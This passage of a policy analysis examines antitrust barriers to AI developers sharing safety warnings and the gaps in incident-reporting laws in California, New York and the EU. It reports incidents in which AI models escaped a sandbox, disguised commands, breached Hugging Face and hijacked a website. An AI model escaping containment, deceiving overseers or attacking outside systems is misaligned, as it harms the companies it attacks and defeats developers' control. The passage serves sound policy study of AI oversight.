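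US antitrust enforcers drew a similar line for cybersecurity in 2014. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement covered technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. The analysis suggests that the statement is a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but that it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

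Information about capabilities falls between the two, because rivals can use it to prepare their tests but can also learn about a future product from it. This may be one reason for the Frontier Model Forum's strict list of permitted uses.

In September 2026, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). In October, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption than Amodei had requested, one that would cover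 a coordinated slowdown.

Officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption but mostly open to collaboration on safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine safety collaboration doesn't need an exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

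Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many of them wanted guidance. The chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and asked about agreements to slow or coordinate new capabilities, which raise harder questions than sharing technical warnings does. One expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would make buildings less safe. The court's rejection of this argument suggests that developers can't defend an agreement to slow development just by showing that it would be safer.

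On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, claiming that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement to slow down when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on September 12. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that they also cite the July letter from AI companies' employees as an early sign of coordination.

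The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other companies and move its part of the case to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that a judge had refused to let it separate. That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies broke the law.

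The lawsuit could discourage sharing even though it isn't about technical warnings. The plaintiffs treat public expressions of agreement as evidence of a deal, so a cautious lawyer might advise staff to talk less with competitors about any subject. Official guidance would help only partly. It binds the agencies that issue it but not private plaintiffs, though a court might find it persuasive.

Congress could give firmer protection through an antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the final bill at the start of December.

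PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. This is a serious objection to joint standards or a joint slowdown, which could shut out new competitors. It is a weaker objection to sharing warnings, as long as smaller developers can receive them too.

US developers can probably share technical warnings under current law, but an agreement on pace or release dates carries real legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing law only partly protects such agreements. Antitrust is therefore a poor explanation for OpenAI's failure to warn other developers in May or July, because a notice that models were escaping through a package server would have looked much more like a threat signature than an agreement on release dates.

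### What the reporting laws cover

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require developers to report certain incidents. The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of these laws because an AI system attacked a real company and other developers had something to learn from it.

California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Assembly's analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out doesn't count.

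Nobody died or was hurt in the Hugging Face breach. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to the exclusion for evaluations. Whether the exclusion applies is debatable, because OpenAI's models disguised some of their commands during a test of hacking, not of deception. Even without the exclusion, the state would have had to find that the risk of catastrophe had increased.

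A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, but the law also missed the test breaches at Anthropic and Meta, and a May case in which, according to Reuters, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

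New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version follows California's law closely but sets a much shorter reporting deadline. The EU's AI Act covers serious incidents, including serious harm to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and its code of practice sets deadlines that vary by type of harm. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, though it isn't clear whether the company thought it had to.

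| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception by a model | Largely the same as California | Death, or serious harm to health, property, infrastructure, rights or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, less if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | From 2 to 15 days under the code; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
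| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities |
| How other developers could learn of it | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | Yearly reports by the office | No routine duty to share lessons |
| Hugging Face breach | Below the threshold | Law not yet in force | OpenAI notified the authorities |

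None of these laws gives other developers a quick or certain way to hear about a failure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) says that California officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but a rival with the same fault may have to wait for a yearly summary, and officials will have removed details that would help it recognise the fault.

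California's reporting system is open to the public as well as to developers, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), so a victim such as Hugging Face could use it. But a victim may know only that some AI agent attacked it, and a state office can't easily warn the right company without knowing whose agent it was.

### GovAI's recommendations and the case against broad triggers

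GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published seven recommendations for these laws on September 18, 2026. Each one addresses a weakness that the breaches of that year had exposed:

| Recommendation | What it might have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report in late May that models were getting online |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach and the breaches in Irregular's tests would have counted |
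| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Investigators could have looked at the warnings OpenAI missed |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose models had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators could have relied on network logs as well as transcripts |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Google might have said something before a newspaper did |
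| Require repair plans, check them, and share lessons across the industry | Other developers would have had a regular way to learn from a failure |

Only the last recommendation would reliably get the information to other developers, so without it the first six would do much less to improve developers' decisions. The information would also need to arrive quickly. Under a 15-day deadline, OpenAI could have waited until about mid-June to report what it saw in late May. An official would then have had to recognise that the problem might affect others, which might have been too late to prevent Anthropic's breach that month. Anthropic's January breach might still have gone unreported because nobody had noticed it, though better records would have made it easier to find.

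The Frontier Model Forum warned in May against making the legal triggers for reporting too broad. It worries that broad triggers will produce too many reports, and that companies will interpret vague definitions differently, making their reports hard to compare. It also argues that a broad legal duty might make companies less willing to discuss early signs of trouble informally.

The forum's members would have to obey the rules it is discussing, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. The concern about volume is still fair, but the voluntary alternative didn't visibly help with the breaches of 2026. The forum would have a stronger argument if it could cite a near miss that one member had shared and another had acted on.

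A law could require a full report for serious incidents and only a short, confidential notice for near misses, with no penalty for an event reported in good faith. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents and considers both compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels for reporting. To keep the number of notices manageable, the law could name specific events, such as a model reaching the internet from a test that should have been closed. This would have covered OpenAI's discovery in May but not every failed test. It would also miss any new kind of failure that nobody had thought to name.

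Some AI companies now support stronger rules. On August 3, the chief executive of Hugging Face called for laws that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, and on August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

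Congress may also replace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would give the federal government control over the subject of California's, New York's and Illinois' frontier safety laws. By the end of November, one of the bill's two authors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to require more incident reporting and to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes. The reports may not reach other developers unless the new version requires someone to pass them on.

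### Singapore's proposal

A national law can miss a failure in another country. At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that countries would first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong preferred this to designing an elaborate new international system from the start.

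Wong pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures and near misses. Many of these incidents wouldn't trigger the existing laws. A hospital or a ministry has less reason than a developer to hide a model's failure, so the pilot could collect reports that developers would never send, including some about failures the developers don't know about.

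But the users often wouldn't be able to explain the cause, because they can't see how the developer trained or tested the model. Somebody would have to take each report to the developer, and then tell other developers whose models might have the same fault. Wong said the lessons shouldn't stay within one country or company, but the proposal as reported leaves open how they would reach developers. It isn't clear whether any country has joined the pilot since.
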